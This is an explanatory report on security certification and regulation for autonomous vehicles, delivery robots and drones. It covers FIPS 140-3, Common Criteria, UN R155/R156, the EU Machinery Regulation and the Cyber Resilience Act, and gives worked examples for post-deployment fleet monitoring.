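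FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, which are the chips, devices or programs that store keys and use them. It has four levels:

- Level 1 requires approved algorithms and ordinary production-quality parts, with no special physical protection.
- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering, and separate roles for users and administrators.
- Level 3 adds a strong enclosure that erases keys if someone opens a cover, and requires each user to prove their identity. The module must also withstand unusual temperatures and voltages or shut down safely.
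- Level 4 requires tamper detection on every side and protection against fault injection.

A module's overall level is the lowest it achieves in any area tested. A buyer should also check the certificate's age, because the US standards institute NIST had scheduled certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to be retired on 21 September 2026.

Common Criteria, whose attack-potential scores carmakers have borrowed, gives a product two ratings that buyers often confuse. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, describes how thoroughly evaluators examined the product's design and development. A separate grade, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, describes how strong an attacker the product resisted. This second rating matters more for a chip that a thief may have at home. Secure elements often have AVA_VAN.5, which means the evaluators found no practical attack for someone with "high"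 attack potential.

Neither certificate covers the robot around the chip. If a thief bypasses the main processor's secure boot, a certified secure element will sign false reports for the thief, because its specification allows it. Each certificate also applies to only one version in one configuration, and a robot maker may switch on a function that the evaluators assumed would stay off.

Certifying each protection separately doesn't show that the whole machine is protected. MITRE's *Evaluating Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2020 account of a talk by the researcher Andres Molina-Markham, notes that evaluating one protection is hard and that evaluating a system with several protections against several threats is harder. A staged theft can test the protections together, but the result applies only to the design tested and depends on the skills of the team that attempts it.

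### Rules for road vehicles

In countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, a driverless taxi generally needs type approval, which is official permission to sell a vehicle model. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, sets the cybersecurity conditions. Before approval, the maker must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing". The maker also needs a certificate for its security management, valid for at most three years.

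The approval authority or its laboratory then tests a vehicle by sampling, focusing on high risks, to confirm that the maker has implemented the measures it documented. These tests don't show that attackers will fail. Suppose a maker documents 60 measures and five of them don't work. If the authority picks ten at random, it has a 39 percent chance of missing all five. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, describes the approach as audit-based, with interviews and assessments of management systems.

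R155 covers physical tampering. Its list of threats includes the theft of keys, debug ports left over from development, and replacement sensors. But its only remedy for altered hardware is to "prevent and detect unauthorized access", and it doesn't specify how strong an enclosure must be or how quickly it must respond.

The list covers sensor deception less evenly. It names false satellite signals and a magnet held against a gearbox sensor, but not light aimed at cameras or lidar. A general entry on interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" might include light attacks, and makers must also consider any other relevant risk. The listed remedy for false satellite messages is to verify their authenticity and integrity, but a replayed genuine signal can pass that check. Comparing data from different sources, which the list suggests elsewhere, is the better defence.

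R156 is the companion regulation for software updates. According to Intecs Solutions (2021), the vehicle must ensure that updates are authentic, restore its functions if an update fails, and start an update only when it has enough power. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) also requires the manufacturer to record what each update may affect and confirm that it passed its checks. These requirements fit the update tests above, but R156 doesn't cover sensor deception or a thief who opens the vehicle to copy its data.

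In the EU, R155 has applied to new types of cars, buses and lorries since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, with later dates for small production runs. R156 has applied to all new types since July 2024. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, R156 has also applied since 7 July 2026 to new complete vehicles whose makers send updates that affect approved characteristics.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules are not yet in force. The UN sent the draft, Regulation 185, to the participating countries on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object by then.

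The new rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach can cover new attacks that a fixed test would miss, but the result depends on how well the authority questions the maker. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which makers would report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, even if nobody had yet compromised it.

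The United States does not use the UN approval system. Makers there certify their own vehicles, and federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. States can add conditions, such as California's 2026 rules on emergency access.

### Rules for delivery robots, sensing stations and drones

A pavement robot isn't normally approved as a road vehicle, so in the EU it comes under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which applies from 20 January 2027. According to Nemko Digital's summary, Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires makers to ensure that connecting another device doesn't create a hazard and to secure control systems and software against tampering. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its critical hardware and software, and a signed log is well suited to this.

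CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) urged the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to December 2027, to match the Cyber Resilience Act. But IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which lists changes up to 27 July 2026, shows no postponement. IBF Solutions also reports industry concern that the planned standard, prEN 50742, would come too late, so makers may have to comply without a finished standard. Further requirements for high-risk AI in machinery are due by 2 August 2028.

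The Machinery Regulation is about health and safety, so it covers tampering that could make a robot run someone over but not the theft of its AI model. It also requires that losing the network not lead to a hazard and that "external radiation does not interfere with its operation". The radiation rule does not mention deliberate attacks, but read literally it would cover a laser shone into the camera and a satellite jammer. No robot could meet it for every possible light source.

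The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with a data connection, except type-approved vehicles and some other groups that have their own rules. Makers must deliver products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and include a 24-hour limit for giving a first warning about a flaw that attackers are using. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

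| Rule | Physical tampering | Sensor deception |
|---|---|---|
| R155 | Named, with general remedies | Partly named; no light attacks |
| R156 | Only as far as it affects updates | Not covered |
| Machinery Regulation | Covered if it could cause a hazard | Not named; the radiation rule may apply |
| Cyber Resilience Act | General duty to protect data and programs | Not named |

A remote sensing station without moving parts isn't legally machinery, so only the Cyber Resilience Act of these four applies to it. Survey drones come mainly under aviation law. In the EU, an autonomous flight normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. A drone without an aviation certificate may also come under the Cyber Resilience Act.

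An owner could meet all these rules and still have a robot that a torch can blind, so the sensor tests are worth doing even where no authority asks for them.

### Checks after deployment

R155 requires carmakers to report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether their defences still work. It also requires them to deal with flaws "within a reasonable timeframe" but sets no number of days. Owners of other machines can use the same yearly review, with four measurements.

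Time to fix should run from the first report of a flaw until the patch is installed, because a robot remains exposed until then. If a maker takes 30 days to write a patch for 2,000 robots, the fleet accumulates 60,000 robot-days of exposure. If 100 robots then go another 60 days without the update, they add 6,000 robot-days.

The reported share of updated robots depends on which robots the owner counts. Suppose 1,950 of 2,000 robots are in contact and 1,940 of them have the new version. A backend that counts only the robots in contact would show 99.5 percent, but the true share may be only 97 percent. The 50 silent robots belong in the total, since someone may be blocking their updates.

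Unexplained losses of contact are easier to interpret when they are grouped by location. If robots lose contact at a typical street corner once every two weeks on average, the chance of four or more losses there in one week is about 0.2 percent. Across 500 such corners, a cluster like this will still occur by coincidence almost once a week. When one appears, the owner should first ask whether the phone network had a fault and then send someone to look.

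Staff should inspect every robot that comes back from a theft, a repair or a long loss of contact, and compare any signs of opening with the service records. The owner can measure how well these inspections work by secretly opening some robots. If staff find 16 of 20, they miss about a fifth, so if they find eight opened robots in a year, the true number is probably about ten. Before a robot that was opened without authorisation returns to the street, staff should replace its keys and search it for added parts.
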